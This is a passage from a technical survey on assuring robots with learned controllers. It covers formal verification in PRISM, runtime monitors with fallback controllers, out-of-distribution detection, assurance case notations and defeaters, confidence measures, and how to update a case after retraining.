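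The team used PRISM, the tool also used to analyse the delivery vehicle's Markov model, to calculate probabilities. They assumed that each move carries a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone, and that each new radiation reading has an 8% chance of being at warning level and a 2% chance of being critical. Under these assumptions, a robot that makes all four moves has a 0.99⁴, or about 96%, chance of avoiding the forbidden zones. The team chose the percentages for illustration, so such results don't estimate the risk in a real facility.

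An assessor reading the published PRISM model would find an error in one formula. The formula should express that critical radiation always leads to Emergency Retrieval, but as printed it requires every mission to encounter critical radiation and enter that mode. More than nine missions in ten never encounter critical radiation, so the formula is false even if the wrapper works perfectly.

The other problem is a race between two parts of the model. The model doesn't require the robot to wait for the wrapper, and PRISM chooses between the available commands with equal probability. After a critical reading in Patrol mode, the modelled robot is therefore as likely to drive on to the next point as to stop. Both problems concern the PRISM model and are easy to correct, but they show why someone should compare each formula and model with the requirement in words.

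The study included no learned component. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave that to future work.

In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate much of this process. Engineers use a template to write each requirement in restricted English. Software turns it into a formal statement, which the engineers check with FDR, PRISM or the theorem prover Isabelle, whichever is suitable. Another program inserts the results into the assurance case. Templates should reduce mistakes like the one in the radiation formula, though an error in a template would affect every requirement that uses it.

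The case studies are a robot that removes screws, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a mail delivery robot and a high-voltage controller. The introductions to these systems mention no neural network, and the method verifies state machines, not network weights. Engineers could include a learned policy in such a model only by assuming how it behaves.

### Handing over to a simple controller

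A robot with a Simplex architecture has both a learned controller that is too complex to verify and a simpler fallback controller that engineers can verify. The learned controller operates the robot in normal conditions. A runtime monitor watches the robot, and a switch hands control to the fallback when the robot nears danger. Zheng and colleagues use this architecture as the last layer of their scheme for assuring whole systems.

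A runtime monitor that can switch the robot to a fallback controller gives an assessor a useful claim: the robot avoids a stated hazard whatever the network outputs, provided that the monitor, the switch and the fallback work. The claim doesn't depend on the network's size or training. The team still needs evidence that each of these three parts works.

Timing comes first, because the monitor must trigger the switch while the fallback can still prevent the accident. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at speed v, and T is the longest possible time between the danger arising and the brakes taking effect. During that time, the network might accelerate the robot at up to a. If the fallback brakes at a rate b, the robot needs a distance of

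D = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

At 2 metres per second, with T at 0.3 seconds and both a and b at 1 metre per second squared, D is about 3.3 metres. An engineer who considered only the braking distance, v²/(2b), would set the monitor to switch at 2 metres, and the robot could hit the wall.

The monitor can also calculate which states the robot could soon reach. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli, describes a system by Musau and colleagues that repeats this reachability analysis while the robot runs. Each analysis starts from the robot's current state and covers only a short time ahead, so the calculated range of states grows less than it would in an analysis of a whole mission.

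The fallback must also be safe from the state in which it takes over. If a wet floor halves the braking rate in the example, D rises to about 5.9 metres, and a proof that assumes a dry floor no longer applies. Stopping may also be unsafe. A drone can't simply switch off its motors, and the nuclear inspection robot halts where it has just measured critical radiation, so a person may have to go there to retrieve it. If the network, the monitor and the fallback share a faulty range sensor that overstates the distance to the wall, all three act on the wrong distance.

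Finally, the robot must not switch controllers too often. If the network drives back towards the limit whenever it regains control, the robot will stop and start repeatedly and may never finish its task. Requiring a wider safety margin before handing control back can help. Even occasional false alarms matter when a robot only narrowly meets a requirement. The delivery vehicle, for example, passed its internal tests by only two arrivals. If a monitor had wrongly ended 2% of its successful missions, the vehicle would have fallen about ten arrivals short of the requirement.

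The team therefore has to test the whole robot as well as each part. It again needs 299 trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous approaches.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A distance monitor detects one known hazard. A robot may also need out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether its inputs still resemble its training data. Many detectors measure how far a new input lies from the training data. Others use a second network trained to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, and raise an alarm when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

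For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a sequence of states can reveal more than a single reading. Hodge, Paterson and Habli describe detectors that learn how the robot normally moves in response to its actions, then compare each predicted state with the real one. If a car's tyres lose grip, such a detector might flag the problem because the car slides further than predicted, even though every camera image looks normal.

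An unfamiliar input can be harmless. The review gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may trigger an alarm, although its colour is irrelevant to the task. Familiar inputs can also cause failures. A network may never have learned a rare traffic sign that appears in its training data, and a detector that only compares inputs with that data won't flag the sign. Hodge, Paterson and Habli therefore criticise studies that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety.

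False alarms are a problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones. In 100,000 inputs, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven will be correct. Operators may soon stop trusting the detector. Making it less sensitive reduces the false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

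Detection also takes time. If a detector needs half a second of readings before it can raise an alarm, T in the stopping example grows from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, and the required distance grows from 3.3 to about 5.8 metres. Hodge, Paterson and Habli found that very few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer consider the worst-case time, which this calculation requires.

Testing a detector of unfamiliar inputs is difficult because the team can only supply the ones it has thought of. The review warns that a detector may do well on these and poorly on new ones. High scores with fog and darkness, for instance, give little evidence that the detector would flag a cracked lens. Its alarms can still prompt the developer to revise the assurance case afterwards.

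### Does a proof about a model apply to the robot?

The main objection to all this formal evidence is that it concerns an abstraction, and the real robot may behave differently. In one of the competition tasks, the result depended on a detail of timing that an engineer might have considered harmless. A network has to bring a simulated pendulum within a required range of angles after half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that it does, assuming that the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The same controller failed under the fourth tool's assumption of continuous updates. It also failed in the version that Akinwande and colleagues used, where the pendulum itself moves in steps.

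The proofs for the braking car have a similar limitation. They use images from a program that draws what the camera might see at each distance, with four small sources of variation. They cover every image the program can produce within those limits, but they cover a dirty lens or low sun only if the program can draw them.

One reply is to include the likely errors in the model. Suppose the range sensor on the robot approaching the wall can overstate the distance by up to 0.3 metres. The same analysis then shows that the robot never gets closer than 1.7 metres, instead of 2. If the rest of the model is right, whether the robot hits the wall depends on the sensor's largest error, which the team can investigate directly. This works as long as the assumed limit is correct. If the wall is glass and the sensor's laser passes through it, the error may be several metres.

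A runtime monitor can also check a proof's assumptions while the robot runs. This helps with anything the robot can measure soon enough to act on, such as its speed or its software's response time. It helps less with tyre grip, which the robot may be able to measure only when it brakes.

Proof tools can also find design errors even when the model of the physical world is crude. If the wrapper's state machine can get stuck in the model, the real software probably can too, provided the programmers followed the design. Formal evidence about handwritten software is therefore stronger than formal evidence about a network and its surroundings, which also depends on accurate models of the physics and the sensors. Zheng and colleagues list the accuracy of abstractions as an open research problem.

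The objection therefore means that a proof alone does not show that the robot is safe, but a proof can still support a claim if there is separate evidence for the claim's assumptions. Some of that evidence is easy to collect. The team can run the physical robot from the starting states in the proof and compare its measured positions with the calculated ranges. If a position falls outside its range by more than the measurement error, the model is wrong. Positions inside the ranges support the model only for the floors, speeds and sensors used in those runs.

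## How the assurance case is built and challenged

The assurance case combines the results of trials, proofs and runtime monitoring into one argument that an outsider can check. Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, but engineers developed most of their present structure in the 1990s. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces that structure to researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard, who built on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin.

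Toulmin described how people support a conclusion they can't prove. They offer data for a claim, along with a warrant, which is the reason the data supports it. They should also state any rebuttals, meaning circumstances in which the claim would fail. For the simulated delivery vehicle, the data might be 500 missions, the warrant might be that the simulator behaves like a real vehicle, and one rebuttal might be that real floors are sometimes wet.

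### One argument in two notations

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), engineers draw the argument as a diagram and use shapes to distinguish the kinds of statement. Rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies for splitting a claim, and circles hold references to evidence, called solutions. Rounded rectangles hold context, such as the meaning of a term, and ellipses hold assumptions and justifications. The current rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

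Engineers can also write the same structure as indented text. This small argument uses the delivery vehicle's verification results:

- **Goal G1:** The delivery vehicle collides in at most 10% of missions in its operating domain.
  - **Context C1:** The operating domain is an area with one obstacle, eight unsafe zones and a goal, in random positions.
  - **Assumption A1:** The simulated vehicle moves like the physical one.
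  - **Strategy S1:** Consider random starts and starts beside the obstacle separately.
    - **Goal G2:** The limit holds for random starts.
      - **Solution Sn1:** Log of 500 missions with 27 collisions.
    - **Goal G3:** The limit holds for starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.
      - **Solution Sn2:** Log of 250 missions with 19 collisions.

Adelard's notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has fewer kinds of statement but pays more attention to the steps between them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, allow five kinds of step. Decomposition divides a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Concretion gives a vague term a precise meaning, calculation works out a value or proves it, and evidence incorporation attaches evidence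 directly to a claim. A side claim explains why a step is valid. In CAE, the same argument might look like this:

- **Claim 1:** The delivery vehicle collides in at most 10% of missions in its operating domain.
  - **Argument (substitution):** Replace the physical vehicle with the simulated one.
  - **Side claim:** The simulated vehicle moves like the physical one.
  - **Claim 2:** The simulated vehicle collides in at most 10% of missions.
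    - **Argument (decomposition):** Consider random starts and starts beside the obstacle separately.
    - **Side claim:** No other group of starts is more dangerous than these.
    - **Claim 3:** The limit holds for random starts.
      - **Argument (calculation):** The 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 7.4%.
      - **Evidence:** Log of 500 missions with 27 collisions.
    - **Claim 4:** The limit holds for starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.
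      - **Argument (calculation):** The 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 11%.
      - **Evidence:** Log of 250 missions with 19 collisions.

Both versions use the same evidence, but the gaps are easier to see in the CAE version. Neither side claim has any support, and the bound under claim 4 is above the limit, so the evidence doesn't establish that claim. Someone reading the GSN version might work out that 19 collisions in 250 missions is 7.6% and check nothing else. But an author could add the missing steps in GSN or leave them out of CAE. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their own outlines to save space. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that GSN and similar notations help people lay out an argument but give little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

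### Ways to split the top claim

A claim such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe" is too broad for any one piece of evidence, so engineers split it into smaller claims. Many follow a six-step method by Tim Kelly, who did much to establish GSN while at York. They state a claim, define its terms, choose a strategy for supporting it, state what the strategy relies on, and write the smaller claims that result. They repeat these five steps until evidence can support the resulting claims directly, then attach that evidence as the sixth step.

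In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) applies the method to an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and context notes define the pump, "adequately safe" and "routine use". He splits this claim by hazard, with one claim each for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The weak point of this split is the hazard log. If the log omits a hazard, the case has no claim about it, and nobody looks for the evidence.

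Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the driverless car company Wayve, divide the assurance case by lifecycle stage into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. They break each part into steps and examine each step under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. A team can use the resulting grid to find questions to ask, such as whether the people who label the data are competent. But a completed grid doesn't show that the answers are right, and the evidence about a single hazard may be spread over many boxes.

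Bloomfield and colleagues provide templates that can be used to divide an assurance case by component. One covers a learned sensor, and another covers a safety monitor whose three guards check the environment, the health of the equipment and the vehicle's behaviour. Each engineering team can then support the claims about its own component, but the case also needs a claim that the components are safe together.

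A split by hazard usually works best at the top of the case. Hawkins argues that the core of a safety case, which he calls the risk argument, should contain only claims with a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. Claims about staff competence or the quality of a testing tool go into separate confidence arguments, each linked to the point it supports. Mixing the two makes cases long and rambling, and readers lose sight of the danger. Most claims in a lifecycle split are about how well people did their work, so they fit better in confidence arguments than at the top.

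He also separates operational arguments from the rest, so that operators can find the claims that depend on what they do. The operator of a delivery robot, for example, could look up the requirement for dry floors without reading about the reward function.

Authors should record an assumption next to the claim that relies on it. In GSN an assumption is drawn as an ellipse, and in CAE it is a claim that the author asserts without support. The position of an assumption shows how much depends on it. If A1 in the example is false, the results no longer support G1, although they still describe the simulated vehicle. An assumption about how accurately the log records collisions near the obstacle would affect only the branch under G3.

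### Filling in a pattern

Many robots raise the same safety questions, so engineers reuse arguments that have worked before. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes templates, which are blueprints for a complete case, from patterns, which are smaller arguments that each address one recurring problem.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, provide two patterns for cars that take spoken or written instructions. They try the patterns on SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that takes in camera images and a user's instructions and outputs driving actions and a commentary. Taking instructions creates a hazard that ordinary driverless cars don't have, because a passenger may tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. One pattern is for arguing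 that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern.

The patterns contain placeholders, which the safety team fills in as follows:

1. List what the system has to do. SimLingo has five functions, such as reaching its destination and rejecting dangerous instructions.
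2. List the situations in which it has to do them. Yu and colleagues use nine, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing.
3. Work out what happens if a function fails in each situation, and rate how severe, how likely and how controllable the result would be. Do the same for safe instructions, but without the ratings.
4. Put the system's name and the situations into the pattern, so that "the system rejects dangerous instructions" becomes a set of claims about SimLingo at an intersection, while overtaking and so on.
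5. Search the system's documents for evidence to attach to each of the lowest claims.

A pattern saves work and passes on other people's experience, but it also makes it easy to fill in blanks without thinking. Bloomfield and colleagues contrast templates that need only a few details, like a form for making a will, with ones that handle the routine parts and leave the thinking to the user. They intend theirs as scaffolding and discuss the issues alongside each diagram. Habli and colleagues found very few reports of pattern reuse, particularly between organisations, mainly because few people publish their experiences.

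### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 for systems that conventional cases handle badly. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), describes conventional cases "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. The approach keeps CAE's claims, arguments and evidence, its five kinds of step, and its side claims. It adds a systematic search for defeaters. It also adds reusable sub-cases called theories, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes as templates that authors fill in for a particular system.

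*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. The delivery vehicle offers an example of each:

- **A rebutting defeater** is a reason why a claim may be false. Suppose the claim is that the vehicle never spends more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. It averaged 23.48 steps when it started near the obstacle, so the claim is false.
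- **An undermining defeater** is a reason to distrust the evidence. The verifiers counted a collision when the vehicle came within 0.1 metres of the obstacle's position, so a vehicle with a wide load might hit the obstacle without adding to the count.
- **An undercutting defeater** is a reason why the evidence could be correct and the claim still false. The average over random starts might hide a dangerous group of starts.

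In the last of these, the claim is that the simulated vehicle collides in at most 10% of missions from any starting point in its operating domain. The evidence is the 500 random missions, which gave an upper bound of 7.4% on the average collision rate. The defeater is that random placement rarely starts the vehicle beside the obstacle, so it could crash often from there without raising the average much.

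The 250 near-obstacle missions are a partial answer. They put the upper bound on the collision rate at about 11%, which rules out a rate of 20%, for example, but not one of 10.5%. A fresh set of 500 near-obstacle missions could settle the matter, because the upper bound would be just under 10% if the vehicle collided at the same rate. The team would have to plan this as a new test, since adding missions to the old one until it passed would be optional stopping.

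Suppose the team decides not to run the test. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case under Assurance 2.0 isn't complete until its authors have either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The residual doubt here is that the collision rate beside the obstacle may be as high as 11%. That may be acceptable at a site where the vehicle seldom starts beside an obstacle, because the bound for random starts is well within the limit, but it would not be acceptable where every mission starts that way.

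The doubt about the simulator in the first side claim remains until the team tests a physical vehicle or limits the top claim to the simulated vehicle.

The person who wrote a claim may not be the best person to challenge it. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters to the templates. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which Chen and colleagues explain as meaning that no credible new information would overturn the safety judgement. This is hard to achieve for a learned controller, because any unfamiliar building or road might provide such information.

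### The dispute over confidence figures

After the search for defeaters, someone has to judge whether the remaining doubt is small enough. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) divides methods for judging this into qualitative ones, which typically rely on expert judgement and defeaters, and quantitative ones, which calculate a number. Bloomfield and colleagues expect assessors to make a qualitative judgement in many situations, dealing with the defeaters until none seems significant and then calling their confidence "adequate".

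A simple count is a compromise between the two. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probabilities", which state how many of the defeaters a team has resolved, such as eight out of ten. Despite the name, they aren't probabilities, and they don't show how much resolving each defeater should raise confidence. The two unresolved defeaters could be the most important, and a team could improve its score by listing trivial defeaters and resolving them.

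Other methods calculate a numerical level of confidence in the top claim. In a Bayesian belief network, engineers estimate how probable each basic claim is and how strongly it affects the claims above it, and software calculates the probabilities of those higher claims. Dempster–Shafer theory lets engineers leave some belief unassigned when evidence is missing.

Rushby (2017) gives a good reason to measure confidence numerically. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical airborne software and only 26 for Level D software, whose failure would do less harm. Level D developers save effort and presumably have less confidence in the result, but nobody can say how much less without a measure.

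The usual objection to calculating confidence in an assurance case is that the inputs are guesses. A white paper from the software company BlackBerry QNX warns that rough estimates such as "about 60%" and "about 75%" can produce a confidence of 78.73662772635% in the overall argument, and that this precision may mislead readers. It also acknowledges that without numbers, engineers can't vary one input and see how much the result changes.

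Confidence in a top claim also depends on how the doubts about its supporting claims are related. Suppose a top claim needs 20 supporting claims to be true, and engineers are 99% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the confidence in all 20 together is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If all the doubts come from one source, such as a simulator that is either right or wrong, it is 99%. If no two of the claims could be false at once, it is 80%. Someone therefore has to estimate how the doubts are related, which is often harder than estimating the doubts themselves.

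Rushby reports that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites their work for the criticism that assurance cases capture confidence and uncertainty poorly.

*Certus* (2025) presents a way to calculate confidence in an assurance case from verbal ratings. The people building the case rate their confidence in each part with terms such as "high" or "very low". The software represents these terms as fuzzy sets, which have gradual boundaries, and carries them up the argument. Effort also matters, because practitioners have resisted methods that add work. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate that Certus takes less effort on average than Bayesian networks or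 Dempster–Shafer theory, although its decisions are the most complex in the worst case. They do not compare how accurate the methods are.

Numerical estimates are most useful for single claims that rest on counted trials, such as a bound on a collision rate, and for identifying which doubts affect the result most. A single figure for a whole assurance case deserves much less trust. Bloomfield and Rushby sensibly ask for a sound argument before any probabilities, since an argument that omits a hazard is still flawed even if it scores highly.

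### Three published examples

Complete safety cases are rarely public, partly because companies don't want competitors or attackers to see their designs. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, wrote one for the Quanser QCar, a scale-model car for teaching and research. Yuan and colleagues had trained the car with reinforcement learning to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights, with up to three other cars. The operating domain is narrow. The indoor course contains only the cars, and the other cars drive straight ahead, cautiously or aggressively, at one of five speeds up to 1.5 metres per second.

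Sivakumar's hazard analysis produced two goals, preventing collisions and preventing unintended acceleration. The resulting requirements include avoiding collisions at least 96% of the time and performing as expected in every situation within the operating domain. The case cites Yuan and colleagues' results from four scenarios, in which all the cars crossed safely.

That is far too little evidence. If each scenario ran once, four clean runs rule out only collision rates above about 53%, with 95% confidence. Showing a success rate of at least 96% with the same confidence would take 74 clean runs. Four scenarios also can't show what happens in every situation, even in such a small domain.

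The argument itself also has two gaps. The goal about unintended acceleration has no separate requirement, because Sivakumar treats it as part of avoiding collisions. The case also uses the driving results as evidence that the requirements are valid, but a car can meet a wrong requirement. The verification stage of AMLAS was surely relevant, since it calls for the kind of independent tests that the 96% claim lacked, although Sivakumar thought it very unlikely that any stages besides scoping, requirements and deployment would be.

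The SimLingo case describes its hazards better but barely addresses whether the car deals with them. Its top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and the attached context limits this claim to CARLA, a driving simulator where other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions, adversarial instructions and the handling of uncertainty to future work. These are serious omissions for a car that takes orders in ordinary language. "Go now" may be safe or deadly depending on the traffic, but the patterns rely on someone having labelled each instruction as safe or dangerous, a judgement that may be the hardest part of the car's job.

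Another weakness is that the method takes its evidence from the system's existing documents, so it can reveal that a claim has no support but can't supply the missing test. One reason given for accepting safe instructions is that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points in the simulator, which concerns the car's score rather than anyone's safety.

Bloomfield and colleagues' templates are generic, so a team using them has to supply the evidence for its own robot. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system, and list likely defeaters for each. The learned sensor only recognises objects, so a team with a learned controller would have to write its own arguments about the reward and the states that the policy reaches. The monitor template should transfer more easily, because a monitor can limit a controller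 whatever the network outputs. The templates also leave open how to combine separate doubts, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "very much a research topic". Chen and colleagues add that the templates lack a systematic way to check for missing arguments and are laborious to maintain by hand as systems grow.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. The actual safety case was "riddled with errors" and missed the key dangers. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", with cases that were too long, outsourced to industry, short of operator input, and based on the assumption that the aircraft was safe. His review had recommended renaming safety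 cases "Risk Cases".

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, examined safety cases more broadly. Hawkins draws three problems from this and Leveson's other papers on the subject. The first is confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. The second is that companies may write the case after finishing the design, too late to influence it. The third is that the case becomes paperwork. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little time making the system safe. Sivakumar mentions an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages that refers to about 400 other documents.

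A team prone to confirmation bias might have stopped testing the delivery vehicle after the 500 random missions and missed the weakness that the near-obstacle tests exposed.

The notation used to write a safety case may contribute to confirmation bias. BlackBerry QNX's paper refers to some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) encourages the bias, since its users start by looking for an argument that the system is safe. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) ran an experiment on whether the notation affects the structure of an argument. He also notes research showing that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

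Hawkins agrees that all three problems exist but thinks a better process can solve them without new notations. In his method, the people writing the case stop after each new level of claims, look for ways those claims might be wrong, and deal with the problems before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the case. The insulin pump example illustrates the method but doesn't test whether the resulting cases are less biased.

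Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to develop the UK's safety case rules for offshore oil platforms, also defended safety cases in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias and says this is why British and Australian regulators challenge cases so rigorously. He objects to her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. She gave no source, and he says that North Sea data don't support her statement. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the rules took effect, so they can't show whether the rules reduced accidents. Major accidents are also too rare, and have too many causes, for a simple comparison to settle the question.

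Wilkinson also cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the offshore rules improved how companies identify and control hazards, partly because some had never examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered benefits as people in the industry perceived them, so it doesn't show how many accidents the rules prevented.

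Habli and colleagues, who develop and promote safety cases, call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases weak. The main study they found relied on published literature and interviews, and they described reports on large projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They found little serious research into whether the money companies spend on safety cases would do more good if spent on other safety work, such as following detailed technical standards.

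Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare three ways of justifying airborne software: a GSN safety case, a log showing that every hazard is tolerable, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first assess how well the engineers understood how software failures could cause hazards, then count safety incidents over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for an ordinary wheel-braking system but reduce incidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously. This is still a hypothesis, but it is plausible for learned controllers too, because the main alternative to a safety case is to follow an established standard, and Chen and colleagues report that validated standards for end-to-end driving systems are lacking.

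## How the case is updated after a change

An assurance case describes one version of a robot working in one set of conditions, so a change to either can make the case false. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assessing robots, warns that a claim about a deployed robot "can lapse without an obvious failure". The developer therefore needs to know which events should reopen the case and how much of the old evidence is still valid after each one.

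### What can make a case false

Any of these events is a reason to look at the case again:

- Retraining gives the network new weights, so the old test results describe a different policy.
- A new reward changes the behaviour that training encourages, including behaviour the developers were happy with.
- A new or recalibrated sensor changes the numbers that reach the network, even if the network stays the same.
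- A new operating domain, such as a warehouse with two obstacles instead of one, includes situations that nobody has tested.
- The surroundings drift. Floors wear smooth, or staff start leaving pallets in the corridor.
- An incident reveals a hazard that the original analysis missed.
- A runtime monitor shows that an assumption is false, for example because the brakes respond more slowly than a proof assumed.

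*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also lists firmware updates, new payloads, changes to cloud services and new kinds of user as changes. Engineers can't undo every change by reinstalling the old software. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of replacing a gripper, which can invalidate behaviour that worked with the old one.

Some controllers keep learning while in service, so there is no obvious time to stop and check them. Training on field data may improve average performance while weakening a limit that the developers had validated. The practical solution is to save each updated policy as a numbered version and test it before it takes control.

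Under the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, the team weighs the danger of an update against the danger of not updating, which may be greater if someone has found a critical flaw. The speed of response in the templates also depends on the kind of change. A failed component or a cyberattack needs immediate action, a security update can follow the development schedule, and a change in the law may allow much longer.

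### Tracing a change through the argument

The vehicle standards ISO 26262 and UL 4600 divide the work into two phases. Engineers first carry out a change impact analysis to identify the claims and evidence that the change has made doubtful, and then they update the case. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) points out that the standards require this process but don't provide concrete techniques for it. Research on techniques goes back at least to 2001, when Tim Kelly and John McDermid distinguished the parts of a case that a change affects directly from those it affects indirectly, through a "ripple effect".

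In practice the analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. List everything that changed and give each new version a number.
2. Find the evidence that came from an old version.
3. Check whether the argument still covers everything it has to cover.
4. Mark each claim and piece of evidence as reusable, to be rechecked or to be revised.
5. Redo the tests, proofs and analyses that the marks call for.
6. Have someone review the result, and approve the updated case.

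Step 2 is mostly record-keeping. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), Jaradat and Graydon propose attaching a manifest to each piece of evidence, listing the inputs that produced it and their versions. The manifest for a collision log might list policy 1.0, simulator 3.2 and test plan 1.1. When the policy becomes version 1.1, a program can flag the log as out of date. If every input also had a manifest, the program could follow longer chains, such as from the policy to the mission log, then to a Markov model and a calculated probability. Jaradat and Graydon had not implemented the idea.

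A flag only shows that evidence is old, and old evidence may still be right. The marks in step 4 record what the engineers know about the evidence. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) defines the mark "reuse" to mean that the claim still holds, "revise" to mean that it doesn't, and "recheck" to mean that nobody can tell yet.

The method assigns the marks in two passes. In the forward pass, the engineers start at the top claim and examine the arguments. Suppose the delivery vehicle's collision claim rests on one claim about random starts and another about starts beside the obstacle. If the owner adds a second obstacle, the argument needs a further claim about starts between the two obstacles, so the engineers mark the argument "revise". If they can't tell whether an argument is still sound, they mark it and everything below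 it "recheck", because there is little point in repairing evidence for an argument they may have to remove.

The backward pass starts with the evidence and moves up. Each claim takes the worst mark given to its argument or to any claim beneath it. From worst to best, the marks are "revise", "recheck" and "reuse". One doubtful test log can therefore put the top claim in doubt, while claims that don't depend on that log keep their support.

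Murphy and colleagues tried the method on part of a case for a family of 20 medical infusion pumps. They changed the display and added a programmable mode, which brought the number of valid designs to 25. Existing pumps without a display kept all their assurance, while those with one needed a recheck. The programmable pumps needed revision because the new mode introduced an alarm that no claim covered. A company that makes robots in several configurations could use the same approach to avoid reopening the case for every configuration.

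### Retraining the delivery vehicle

The simulated delivery vehicle of Imrie and colleagues needs further work because tests didn't show that it stays within the 10% collision limit near the obstacle. Suppose the developers respond by raising the collision penalty in the reward from 10 to 30 and training a new policy, changing nothing else.

It helps to start by working out how the new penalty changes the vehicle's incentives. If the constant β in the reward is 1 and discounting is ignored, a metre of progress earns one point. When squeezing past the obstacle would bring the vehicle a metre closer to its goal, the old penalty makes the attempt worthwhile if the chance of a crash is below 10%. The new penalty lowers that threshold to about 3.3%, so the vehicle may now stop short of goals that it used to reach.

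It may also spend more time in unsafe zones. A detour with ten steps inside a zone loses one point. Under the old penalty, the detour is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a crash by more than 10 percentage points, but under the new one, a cut of just over 3.3 percentage points is enough. Training may not find these best choices, so the calculations suggest how behavior may shift but don't predict the outcome. They show that a change aimed at the collision requirement also casts doubt on the other two, including the one for arrivals, which the vehicle had barely met.

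Imrie and colleagues list 19 main documents for their process. The table gives a decision for each.

| Document | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System safety requirements, requirements for the component, requirements for the trained model | Reuse | The harm from a collision doesn't depend on the training penalty |
| Descriptions of the surroundings, the vehicle and the learned component | Reuse | The area, the wheels, the sensors and the network's task are the same |
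| Data requirements | Reuse | Training still has to cover the same situations |
| Report justifying the data requirements | Recheck | A more cautious policy may visit different states in training |
| Training plan | Recheck | 500 episodes may no longer be enough |
| Internal test plan | Revise | Its random missions hid the weakness near the obstacle |
| Verification plan | Revise | The developers now know about the near-obstacle test |
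| Development log | Revise | It has to record the new penalty and the reason for it |
| Trained model | Replace | This is the change itself |
| Internal test results | Recheck by running the tests again | They describe the old policy |
| Verification results and verification log | Recheck by running the tests again | They describe the old policy, as does the Markov model |
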